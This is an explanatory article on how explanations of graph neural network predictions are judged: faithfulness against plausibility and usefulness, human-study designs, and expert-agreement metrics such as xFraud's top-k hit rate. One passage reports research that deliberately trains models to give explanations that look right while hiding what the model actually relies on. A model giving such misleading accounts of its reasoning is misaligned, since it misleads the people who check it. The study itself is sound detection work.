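# How to evaluate explanation quality: human judgement of explanatory subgraphs and the automatic metrics meant to track it

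## What is an explanatory subgraph, and what would make it a good explanation?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that makes predictions about graphs, such as whether a molecule is toxic, a payment is fraudulent, or a database of family relations is missing a link. It usually outputs only a probability. An explainer is a method that identifies which parts of the graph the prediction depended on, and the nodes and edges it selects form an explanatory subgraph. It is hard to judge whether a subgraph is a good explanation because "good" has at least three meanings here, and a subgraph can be good in one sense without being good in the others.

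### Graphs and message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In a graph of a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are entities, such as people or drugs, and each edge is labelled with a relation, so it records one fact, such as "Angela is the daughter of Pierre". Each node usually also has a list of numbers (a vector) that describes it. For an atom, the vector might encode the element.

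A GNN works by updating these vectors over and over. Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks*, break the process, message passing, into three steps. Each node gathers the vectors of its neighbours. It combines them, for instance by adding them up. A small learned network then computes the node's new vector from the result. In the usual notation, where h_v is the vector of node v, one round is:

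new h_v = UPDATE( h_v , AGG{ MSG(h_v, h_u) : u is a neighbour of v } )

MSG produces the message along one edge, AGG combines the messages, and UPDATE merges the result with the node's existing vector. Each round is one layer of the network. After three layers, a node's vector contains information from nodes up to three steps away.

The next step depends on the question. To predict whether a molecule is toxic, the model pools all the atom vectors into one and computes a probability from it. To detect fraud, it may use only the vector of one account, or the vectors of the two accounts in a transfer. To find a missing fact in a knowledge graph, it scores a candidate edge between two entities.

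By the last layer, each vector mixes contributions from a whole neighbourhood, and we can't tell from the vector which of them mattered. The model and the part of the graph that feeds into a prediction fully determine that prediction, so the search for an explanation can be limited to that part. But a graph with M edges has 2^M possible sets of edges, more than a billion for a molecule with 30 bonds, so an explainer can't try them all.

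### What an explainer returns

Many explainers avoid the search by using a soft mask, which gives every edge a weight between 0 and 1. To get a subgraph a person can inspect, the user keeps only the edges above a cut-off, or the k highest-ranked edges. The result is a hard mask, in which each edge is either in or out. The user chooses the size, so the same soft mask can yield an explanation with five bonds or one with ten.

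A soft mask can give a bond a weight of 0.4, but no real molecule contains such a bond. In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) warn that these in-between values may add new meaning or noise to the input, which they call the "introduced evidence" problem. Hard masks avoid this problem but are harder to optimise, because gradient descent can't gradually adjust an edge that is either in or out.

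Three explainers illustrate the main approaches. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois et al., 2019) learns a soft mask over the graph's edges from scratch for each prediction. Gradient descent adjusts the edge weights so that the model's prediction on the masked graph matches the original, while penalties keep the mask small and push its values towards 0 or 1. A threshold then removes edges with low weights.

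In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) introduced PGExplainer to avoid that repetition. It trains one small network across many predictions. The network scores each edge using the vectors the GNN has already computed for the two nodes the edge connects, so it can rank the edges of a new graph without retraining.

Both methods start from the same objective, which is to find the subgraph G_S that has the greatest mutual information with the prediction Y:

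MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The trained model does not change, so H(Y) is constant, and the task is to find a small subgraph that leaves the model's prediction as certain as possible. The objective does not measure whether the subgraph makes sense to people.

Edges that score well individually may be scattered across the graph, so Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, search only among connected subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, prunes nodes from the full graph until the remainder is below a size limit, using a tree search to choose which prunings to try. It scores each candidate subgraph by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of the average change in the model's output when the candidate joins various sets of surrounding nodes.

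These methods all explain a model after it has been trained. Some GNNs instead produce an explanation as part of making each prediction. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design, in which one module extracts a subgraph and another makes the prediction from it, so the subgraph also serves as the explanation. Researchers also extract subgraphs from inside language models, as attribution graphs of internal features.

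### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

The standard vocabulary comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about language processing. It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The terms are older than the paper, but Jacovi and Goldberg added the demand that researchers say which of the two they are evaluating, since many did not and some conflated them. In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst possible outcome.

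An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a job better. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explainable AI, treats usefulness as a separate component and illustrates it with mammograms. A model that estimates breast density should highlight the dense tissue for the radiologist. Highlighting another region might look reasonable in some contexts, but it would not help with that task.

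An invented case shows how much the three can differ. A GNN predicts whether molecules cause mutations. Chemists associate mutagenicity with nitro groups (one nitrogen and two oxygens), but most of the mutagenic molecules in the training data also happened to contain a carbon–chlorine bond, and the model learned to rely on the chlorine. For a molecule that contains both a nitro group and a carbon–chlorine bond, the model predicts mutagenicity with a probability of 0.55, and a chemist has to decide whether to pay for a laboratory test.

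Suppose the explainer highlights the carbon–chlorine bond. This explanation is faithful, but it looks absurd to her, so she takes it for a software fault and makes the same decision she would have made without it. If the explainer highlights the nitro group instead, she finds the explanation thoroughly convincing, although the model did not use that group. This doesn't improve her decision either, because she had already noticed the nitro group.

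Or suppose a bug makes the explainer highlight a few scattered bonds that played no part in the prediction and make no chemical sense, but only when the model's probability is close to one half. The chemist has learned that scattered highlights tend to go with wrong answers, so she orders the test when she sees them, and over a year she makes fewer mistakes than colleagues who see no explanations. The highlights are useful to her even though they are neither faithful nor plausible.

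The bug follows a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, who imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with this system, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model decides. An explanation's usefulness also depends on who is using it. The carbon–chlorine explanation was no use to the chemist, but an engineer debugging the model would want it more than either of the other two.

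### The same gaps in real models

It is easy to train a model that is right for the wrong reason. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) labelled real molecules using 16 invented rules for "binding" to a protein, then trained two kinds of graph network on the labels. For a rule that required a primary amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, one of the networks scored an AUC of 0.995 on unseen molecules (1.0 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance). But when the researchers used an attribution method to find the atoms behind each prediction, those atoms matched the rule with an AUC of only 0.7.

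Either the attribution method was poor or the network had learned something other than the rule. To find out, the team altered atoms that had been wrongly credited. For one molecule, the network's score fell from 0.97 to 0.20, although the altered molecule still obeyed the rule. The team found at least one such alteration for every rule on which the attributions had matched badly, and concluded that the network had not learned those rules. An explainer that highlighted the amine, the ether and the phenyl ring would have looked correct to any chemist, but it would have hidden the network's failure to learn the rule.

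A model can even learn to produce such explanations. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies GNNs with built-in explanations. In its simplest example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node. The module that extracts the explanation can compare the numbers of red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The module that predicts the label only needs the selected node's colour. Accuracy is perfect, but the explanation is a node that appears in every graph, so its presence in the graph carries no information about the label.

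The team then trained models to do this deliberately. On a standard set of molecules labelled for mutagenicity, one model was 79.6% accurate, against 80.6% with normal training, while its explanations matched the irrelevant atoms chosen for it with an F1 score of 95 out of 100. In another experiment, the models gave explanations very close to those humans consider correct, but also relied on attributes that the explanations left out. Anyone looking only at the subgraphs would probably have missed this.

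The opposite failure, an explanation that is faithful to the model but baffling to people, occurs in knowledge graphs. *Generating and Evaluating Plausible Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Di Mauro, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts that Angela is the sister of Marco. An existing explainer returned the five training facts with the most influence on that prediction, including that Charlotte is the sister of Colin. That fact may well have influenced the model, which learns a single vector for "is sister of" and adjusts it with every pair of siblings it trains on. The team interviewed only five people, who found such explanations nonsensical and wanted a path instead, such as Angela being the daughter of Pierre and Marco being his son. The team then built an explainer that returns paths, and users favoured it in later tests. The researchers concede that making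 the explanations more plausible may have made them less faithful, because the older method's bound on its approximation error does not carry over to whole paths.

These properties can improve together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes work on text models in which explanations became more faithful and human evaluators also found them less redundant and more helpful. It concludes more broadly that faithfulness and human judgements need not improve together, so researchers have to measure both.

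Usefulness is the least certain of the three. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), empirical studies find little evidence that explanations improve people's decisions, and faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving human understanding.

### What people can judge and what metrics can measure

A chemist can judge whether a highlighted group makes chemical sense, but not whether the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. They therefore rule out human ratings as evidence of faithfulness, along with people's success at a task.

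The second exclusion is open to argument. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of language models that explain their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. This also tests the observer's performance, but at predicting the model rather than at being right about the molecule, which was the chemist's task. Someone who had seen the carbon–chlorine explanation would correctly expect the prediction to change when the chlorine is removed, while someone who had seen the nitro group would get this wrong. Di Mauro and colleagues object that predicting a model is an artificial exercise, since a doctor wants to know whether the diagnosis is correct. That is a fair objection to using the test to measure usefulness, but the test can still measure faithfulness.

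Automatic metrics measure how much the model's output changes when the explanatory subgraph is removed, or when only that subgraph is kept. They don't use human judgement, so they can give the carbon–chlorine bond a high score when no chemist would. They can also be wrong about faithfulness. Azzolin and colleagues found that most existing metrics can fail to flag explanations like the green and violet nodes. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still describes the problem of telling faithful explanations from merely plausible ones as unsolved, mainly because the correct explanation is rarely known outside synthetic data.

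Graph explanations are also harder for people to judge than image explanations. Almost anyone can tell whether the highlighted part of a photograph shows a dog, but judging a highlighted part of a molecule takes training, and in some areas of chemistry and biology even experts do not know the right answer.

Researchers want to know whether automatic metrics agree with human judges, because a metric that people could trust in place of the judges would save a great deal of expensive expert time. But a metric and a judge can disagree and both be right if they measure different things. In the invented case, the chemist would rate the nitro group highly, while a sound metric would score the carbon–chlorine bond higher.

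## How do people judge an explanatory subgraph?

A person's judgement of a subgraph means different things depending on what they saw and which question they answered. Researchers use five main protocols: people pick the best of several explanations, rate one on a scale, review it as experts, use it to predict the model's output, or do a real task with and without it. Picking and rating are the cheapest but reveal the least about the model.

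### Picking the best of several explanations

In a typical survey of this kind, each rater sees a prediction and several explanations of it side by side, without the names of the methods, and picks one. An early example for predicted links appears in *PaGE-Link* (2023), which introduced an explainer of the same name. The team took 100 links from a citation network in which a model recommends papers to authors. For each link, raters saw one explanation from PaGE-Link and two from adapted versions of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. They had to pick the one that best explained "why the model predicts this author will like the recommended paper". The team collected 340 answers, and 78.79% of them favoured PaGE-Link, against 33% if people had picked at random. (No whole number of votes out of 340 comes to 78.79%, so the team may have dropped a few answers.)

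PaGE-Link had two advantages. First, it returns paths from the author to the paper, for instance through a co-author, while the edges that the other two methods pick often connect to neither. Second, the recommendations were artificial. The team had added a link between an author and a paper wherever a short path joined them without passing through very well-connected nodes, and PaGE-Link favours that kind of path.

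Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) copied this design for knowledge graphs in *KGExplainer*. They picked 20 predicted links at random from the test set of Family-rr, a dataset of blood relations, and generated four explanations for each. Kelpie returned separate facts, DRUM and PaGE-Link returned paths, and their own method, KGExplainer, returned a connected subgraph. The raters were graduate students, PhD students and professors, only some of whom knew about knowledge graphs. They saw each predicted link with its four explanations, drawn as graphs with labelled relations and without the methods' names, and chose the one that best explained why the model had predicted that relationship. At least three people answered each question. The raters chose KGExplainer in 65 of 78 answers (83.3%), compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

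The three rivals, including PaGE-Link, the winner of the earlier survey, shared the other 13 votes, so a method's share of the votes depends heavily on its competitors. Size may also have mattered. On this dataset, KGExplainer averaged 9.8 edges per explanation at the setting where it did best on the team's automatic metrics, against 3.1 for PaGE-Link and 8.3 for Kelpie. Raters may simply have preferred explanations with more connected facts. A random connected subgraph would have made a good fifth option, but the team built one for its automatic tests and left it out of the survey.

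The question mentions the model, but raters learn nothing about the model except its prediction. They see people as numbered nodes, joined by relations such as "is father of", so they can work out whether those facts imply the predicted relation but not whether the model used them. If another model made the same predictions for different reasons, and raters saw the same four pictures, every vote would stay the same, although a different picture might now be the faithful one. Baghershahi, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *From Nodes to Narratives*, raise the same objection to explanations that a language model writes after seeing only a GNN's input and prediction. The survey therefore measures plausibility, and KGExplainer's 83.3% means that its subgraphs looked the most sensible to these raters.

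It is also hard to say how precise the 83.3% is. If 78 different people had each judged a different link, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 73% to 90%. But there were only 20 links, and as few as four people could have supplied all the answers. When one explanation of a link is obviously the best, the third and fourth raters add almost nothing. A rater who likes large connected diagrams will probably pick one every time, so 20 answers from that person are close to one opinion repeated 20 times. Statisticians allow for this with a standard correction:

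effective number of answers = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of answers, m is the average number in each cluster (for example, all the answers about one link), and ρ measures how alike the answers within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 3.9 answers per link and ρ = 0.5, the 78 answers count as about 32 independent ones. If raters always agreed about a link, the answers would count as 20, and the interval would widen to roughly 62% to 94%, still far above 25%. Repeated raters could lower the count further, because all the answers from four people with fixed tastes would count as only four.

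*GnnXemplar* (2025) surveyed 60 people, who each compared five pairs showing the same explanation as a subgraph and as text. They chose text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. Of the 60 people, 45 chose text more often, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand surveys. The preference was statistically significant on four of the five questions. Because the content was the same in each pair, the result concerns only the format, and five questions are too few to show how widely it holds.

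### Rating an explanation on a scale

The explanation that wins a vote can still be poor. Ratings can show this because raters can give every option a low score.

Cedro and Martens (2024), in *GraphXAIN*, used ratings to test whether a written narrative improves on a subgraph. They trained one GNN to predict whether a basketball player earns more than the median salary, using the player's statistics and Twitter connections, and another to predict a film's IMDB rating. GNNExplainer produced a subgraph and a list of important features for each prediction, and GPT-4o turned them into a short narrative. Twenty machine learning researchers and practitioners, three quarters of them academics, saw six explanations: for each dataset, one with the subgraph and feature scores, one with only the narrative, and one with both. After each, they rated their agreement with eight statements from 1 (strongly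 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average scores were:

| Quality | Subgraph and feature scores | Narrative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Insightfulness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Confidence | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Convincingness | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Suitability for communicating | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
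| Likely future use | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The narrative scored significantly higher than the subgraph on understandability, satisfaction, convincingness and suitability for communicating. The combination beat the subgraph on all eight measures, but it beat the narrative significantly only on suitability for communicating. Nineteen of the 20 participants called the narratives a useful addition. The three formats rank in the same order on every measure, so the eight scores may largely reflect one general impression.

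GNNExplainer chose the nodes and features in all three formats, so the gain in convincingness came from the prose. GNNExplainer identified only which features mattered, and some of the narratives add GPT-4o's guesses about why. According to one narrative, a player's many games mattered because appearing often "signals competence and reliability". According to another, a film's low box office takings may go with artistic value. A rater who finds such a narrative convincing may be responding to the guess.

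Higher trust is not always a good sign either. In *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (2023), job candidates struggled with a graph explanation until they had guidance and a simplified view. The graph then helped them better understand the system's actual rationale, but made them question the recommendation to some extent. It might well have scored badly on the GraphXAIN statement "This explanation increased my trust in the model's prediction" because it revealed a real weakness.

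Ratings can be more informative about the model if raters see its outputs. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed raters a GNN's outputs on Cora, a network of computer science papers that the GNN sorts into seven topics. Each rater saw the large graph around a paper, a small explanatory subgraph, and two versions of that subgraph, each with a piece cut out. Each graph had a bar chart beside it showing the model's probabilities for the seven topics. Raters scored how well the subgraph reproduced the original prediction, how important each missing piece was, and how far they would accept the subgraph's probabilities in place of the original ones.

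The team chose five papers and made two subgraphs for each, one that reproduced the prediction well and one that reproduced it badly. Ten people rated all ten subgraphs, after the team excluded an eleventh person who had given the same answer to every question. People were much more willing to accept the subgraphs that reproduced the prediction well. Among those, acceptance was even higher when cutting out a piece changed the prediction a lot.

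This evidence is limited because a subgraph that reproduces the prediction has a bar chart like the original one, so raters could have compared the charts and ignored the graphs. The significance tests also used 100 scores per question from only ten people, which raises the same problem as the 78 votes for and against KGExplainer.

### Asking experts

A chemist can spot an impossible mechanism that a student would miss. Experts can mark the important parts of a graph themselves, which are then compared with the explainer's choices, or they can review a finished explanation. Expert review still measures plausibility, but as judged by someone who knows the subject.

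Baghershahi and colleagues developed GSPELL, which passes a GNN's internal vectors to a language model that selects the neighbouring nodes supporting the prediction. In their expert assessment, the experts were the paper's own authors, one for Cora and four for a network of Amazon products. They assessed GSPELL and GNNExplainer on ten predictions per dataset, using the eight qualities from GraphXAIN. They saw the item's text, the predicted label, and the two explanations in random order without the methods' names. Each explanation was a list of its nodes' texts.

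On Cora, GSPELL scored higher on seven of the eight qualities, by 0.1 to 0.5 points, and lower on insightfulness. On the Amazon products, it scored higher on three and lower on five, and no difference was larger than 0.3. The Cora averages come from one person's ten scores, with standard deviations mostly above 1, so differences this small could easily be noise. According to the abstract, GSPELL improves insightfulness, which holds for the Amazon products (3.25 against 2.95) but not for Cora (3.1 against 3.3).

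The blinding was also weak on Cora. Across the test set, GNNExplainer selected about 18 nodes per explanation and GSPELL about two, so anyone who knew the methods could usually have told them apart by the length of the list. The authors published scores that favour the competing method on most qualities for one dataset, which suggests that they did not rate their own method generously, but outside experts would still have been better raters.

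### Predicting what the model will do

In this protocol, often called forward simulation, people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. The experimenters then compare the accuracy of people who saw the explanation with that of people who did not. Predicting the output for an altered input, such as a molecule with one bond removed, is a better test because the explanation of the original input can reveal its label.

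Unlike votes and ratings, correct predictions of the model's output are evidence that an explanation is faithful. Liu and colleagues' raters came close to making such predictions, but they could already see the model's outputs. The survey would have been a prediction test if it had hidden the last two bar charts and asked people to guess the most likely topic.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because even a faithful explanation will fail if nobody can read it. Success doesn't show that an explanation is useful, either. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's success at predicting a model did not indicate whether explanations would help them with a real task.

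### Doing a task with the explanation

Di Mauro and colleagues interviewed people who asked for paths instead of scattered facts. The researchers then tested their path explainer, GradPath, by asking people whether predicted links were true, when half were false. In the first test, 23 colleagues with a background in machine learning judged family relations, some with a path and some with five separate facts from the older explainer. They were right 83% of the time with paths and 35% with separate facts.

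Guessing would have given 50%. The 35% score can be lower than that because the team counted "not sure" as wrong, which combines mistakes with refusals to answer. The team recommends dropping that option in future. People's confidence barely differed between the two kinds of explanation (1.77 and 1.71 out of 2), although their accuracy differed greatly, so measuring confidence alone would have missed the effect.

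The team then ran two tests, each with 105 people who had no background in machine learning, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded anyone who accepted or rejected every prediction or failed easy checks, such as whether Colin is James's son when the explanation says that James is Colin's father. This left only 26 people in the test on family relations and 55 in the test on general facts from Wikidata. In the Wikidata test, accuracy was 58.0% with paths and 44.7% with separate facts.

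A finer analysis scored each answer from −1 (definitely wrong) to 1 (definitely right) and measured its distance from the truth. The average error on the general facts was 0.80 with paths and 0.98 with separate facts. Answering "I can't assess the prediction" every time would give an error of exactly 1, so the separate facts barely helped these people, and the paths helped only modestly.

These results show that one kind of explanation was more useful than another. They can't show how much better either was than no explanation, because nobody judged the links without one. They also reveal little about the model, because the paths worked as evidence about the family. Anyone who learns that Angela and Marco are both Pierre's children can deduce that Angela is Marco's sister, whether or not the model reasoned that way.

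A pilot study in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* compared how people judged predictions with and without explanations. The model, TxGNN, predicts which drugs might treat a disease, and its explanations are multi-step paths between the drug and the disease. Five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions. With explanations, their accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they took longer to decide.

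This is encouraging, but 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so accuracy would have risen even if the explanations only made people more willing to accept the model's predictions. Separate results for the correct and incorrect predictions would show whether this happened. Di Mauro and colleagues avoided the problem by making half of their links false.

### When a more realistic test changes the answer

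Two experiments with professional fraud analysts show how much task design matters. Each explanation listed the six features that had most influenced a model's fraud score, such as the time since the customer's last purchase, rather than showing a subgraph. The same three analysts reviewed payments in both experiments, all of them hard for the model to classify.

In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally added an explanation from one of three standard methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter). They chose the payments so that half were fraudulent.

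The second experiment, by Amarasinghe and colleagues, kept the task but changed much of the design. The team used the actual fraud rate of 15% and more payments for each condition. Analysts could now pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new placebo conditions gave explanations that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

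The team also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the share of possible revenue that the merchant lost through wrong decisions. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even though some lose the merchant more money than others. Under the team's cost assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the merchant $300, while blocking a genuine one costs $80. Accuracy is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 15%, an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

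| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 (%) | Seconds per decision, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| With LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
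| With random features | – | – | 82.7 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

In 2021, the score seemed to make the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. In 2022, the score improved accuracy and the explanations added nothing. The explanations slowed the analysts down without saving the merchant money, and random features did about as well as real explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the first experiment may have confused the analysts, who were used to seeing far less fraud.

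The second paper slightly overstates the reversal. It describes the 2021 accuracy gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

Opinions were a poor guide to performance in both experiments. In 2021, TreeInterpreter received the most favourable questionnaire answers of the three explainers, although accuracy was lowest with it (the differences were not significant). In 2022, analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, although LIME did not improve their decisions. They rated the placebos as poor information, but their decisions were no worse with them.

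The second team had only three analysts, so it couldn't assign different people to different conditions, and everyone went through the stages in the same order. The analysts saw SHAP as their first explainer and the placebos last, when they may already have learned to ignore explanations. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that these explanations didn't help than that real and random explanations are equally good.

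*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) also tested graph explanations against a placebo, with a similar result. Its 30 participants, ten from each of three user groups, chose the best option from a list twice, once after seeing real explanations from a GNN and once after seeing random ones. Their opinion of the system barely changed, and they chose correctly less often with the real explanations. The paper suggests that people disregarded the random explanations and relied on their own reasoning, while the real ones sometimes caused friction by disagreeing with them. Here too, it is uncertain which choices were correct, because the right answers in job recommendation often come from recruiters' own judgements. But if people rate a system about as highly when its explanations are random, a good rating for the real explanations is weak evidence of their quality.

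## How well do explainers match what experts mark as important?

Experts can also mark the important parts of a graph before they see any explanation, so a tidy picture or a well-written narrative can't sway them. Researchers then count how many of those parts an explainer also picks, and they can reuse the marks to score new explainers. A study by eBay and ETH Zurich used this method for fraud detection. It found that a simple measure that ignores the model matched the experts' marks as well as the explainer did.

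### Fraud experts at eBay

*xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a GNN that flags fraudulent transactions. Its graph links each transaction to its buyer, email address, payment token (such as a credit card) and shipping address. To test explanations, the team picked 41 transactions at random from the test set, 18 of them fraudulent, and took everything connected to each one as its "community". The communities averaged 81.56 edges.

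Five experts scored nodes by their importance to the prediction about the central transaction, using 0 for low, 1 for medium and 2 for high. Each node received scores from at least two experts. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged 0.532 and ranged from 0.314 to 0.773. The paper doesn't name the coefficient, but random scores gave −0.006, so zero means chance agreement. Yuan and colleagues object to human evaluation because it depends on each person's subjective understanding, and the gap between the highest and lowest agreement suggests that this was a problem here.

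GNNExplainer weights edges, but the experts scored nodes because they only had information about nodes. The team therefore averaged the experts' scores for each node, then gave each edge the average of the scores at its two ends. This means that no expert ever judged an edge. A link between two important nodes gets a high score even if the link itself is trivial. (Using the sum or the minimum of the two node scores made no substantial difference to the results.)

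### How the top-k hit rate works

The team compared the experts' k highest-scoring edges with the explainer's k highest-weighted edges:

top-k hit rate = (number of edges in both top-k lists) / k

In an invented community with six edges, T is the transaction to explain and U is another transaction. Both used shipping address A and buyer account B, and T also used payment token P and email address E. The experts' average scores are 2 for T and A, 1.2 for U, 1 for B, 0.4 for P and 0 for E.

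| Edge | Experts' score | Explainer's weight |
|---|---|---|
| T–A | 2.0 | 0.98 |
| U–A | 1.6 | 0.76 |
| T–B | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| T–P | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| U–B | 1.1 | 0.41 |
| T–E | 1.0 | 0.52 |

The experts' top three edges are T–A, U–A and T–B. The explainer's are T–A, T–B and T–P. They share two, so the top-3 hit rate is 2/3, or 0.67. The top-5 lists share four edges, which gives 0.80. A random ranking would score k divided by the number of edges on average, which is 0.50 for the top three and 0.83 for the top five. The explainer therefore beats chance at k = 3 but falls just short of it at k = 5, despite the higher hit rate.

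In the real data, an average of 20.90 edges per community shared the highest expert score, so the team drew the experts' top k at random from the tied edges 100 times and averaged the results. Suppose 21 edges tie for first place and an explainer's top five are all among them. All five are correct, but the expected top-5 hit rate is only 5/21, or 0.24, so a low hit rate at small k doesn't prove that an explainer is poor. Another explainer could pick five different edges from the same 21 and get the same expected hit rate, so equal hit rates don't prove that two explainers picked the same edges.

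### A measure that ignores the model does just as well

Across all 41 communities, GNNExplainer had a top-5 hit rate of 0.45, compared with 0.13 for random weights. At k = 20, the rates were 0.90 and 0.70. The random scores at larger k are hard to explain. Doubling k can at most double the hit rate expected by chance, so the random score should rise from 0.13 at k = 5 to no more than about 0.26 at k = 10, but the paper reports 0.45.

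Random weights are also a weak baseline. The team tested 13 centrality measures, which rate edges only by their position in the graph. Edge betweenness, for example, counts the shortest paths between pairs of nodes that run along an edge, so a link that joins two otherwise separate clusters scores highly. At k = 5, the 13 measures scored between 0.441 and 0.469 across all communities, and 11 of them scored higher than GNNExplainer's 0.445.

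The team then built two hybrids of edge betweenness and GNNExplainer, fitted them to the experts' scores on 21 communities, and tested all four methods on the other 20:

| k | Edge betweenness | GNNExplainer | Hybrid (ridge) | Hybrid (grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4554 | 0.4480 | 0.4489 | 0.4555 |
| 10 | 0.7818 | 0.7758 | 0.8112 | 0.7870 |
| 15 | 0.8776 | 0.8847 | 0.8896 | 0.8941 |
| 20 | 0.9621 | 0.9584 | 0.9620 | 0.9628 |
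| 25 | 0.9662 | 0.9595 | 0.9661 | 0.9661 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.8921 for the ridge hybrid at k = 15.)

The top-5 gap between edge betweenness and GNNExplainer amounts to less than one edge across all 20 communities. But edge betweenness doesn't use eBay's GNN, so it would rank every edge the same way whatever the model predicted. It can only be faithful to the model by accident, and it matched the experts about as well as GNNExplainer did, so agreement with these experts is no evidence of faithfulness. GNNExplainer's score may also have come from something other than faithfulness. It gives its highest weights to edges near the transaction being explained, and experts may well look there first too.

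High agreement with experts is not always desirable either. The GNN misclassified 14 of the 41 transactions, raising six false alarms and missing eight frauds. In one false alarm, it assigned a purchase a 0.972 probability of fraud, apparently because many fraudulent orders had used the same shipping address. eBay's investigators found that the account was genuine. A faithful explanation would have to highlight the address that misled the model, even if an expert who knew the purchase was genuine thought the address unimportant.

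### Does the hybrid really win?

Both hybrids compute A × edge betweenness + B × GNNExplainer weight. The ridge version chose A and B by ridge regression on the experts' scores. The grid version tried every value of A from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, with B = 1 − A, and kept the value with the best hit rate on the training communities. Rao and colleagues write that the hybrid "consistently outperforms both GNNExplainer and centrality measures".

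The paper's table supports only half of this claim. Both hybrids beat GNNExplainer at every k shown, but the ridge hybrid loses to edge betweenness at k = 5, 20 and 25. The grid hybrid loses slightly to edge betweenness at k = 25 and beats it by only 0.0001 at k = 5.

Leads this small are well within the noise. At k = 20, the grid search chose A = 1, which makes B zero and the hybrid identical to edge betweenness. The hybrid still scored 0.0007 higher than edge betweenness, presumably because of the random tie-breaking, and that gap is seven times its lead at k = 5. The training results have a similar problem. At k = 5, the grid search could have chosen pure edge betweenness, which scored 0.482 on the training communities, yet the best mix it found supposedly scored 0.460.

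The only sizeable improvement over edge betweenness comes from the ridge hybrid at k = 10, at about 0.3 of an edge per community. But on the communities used to fit it, the hybrid scored 0.608 at k = 10, while edge betweenness scored 0.658. Combining the two methods may help in some communities, but these results don't establish that it improves on edge betweenness alone.

### Pathologists and measurable concepts

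Jaume, Pati and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology*, trained a GNN to classify regions of breast tissue as benign, atypical or malignant. Each region is a graph whose nodes are cell nuclei and whose edges join neighbouring nuclei. A region has 1,468 nuclei on average, too many for anyone to mark, so three pathologists instead ranked five concepts, such as nuclear size and shape, by how useful each is for telling two of the classes apart.

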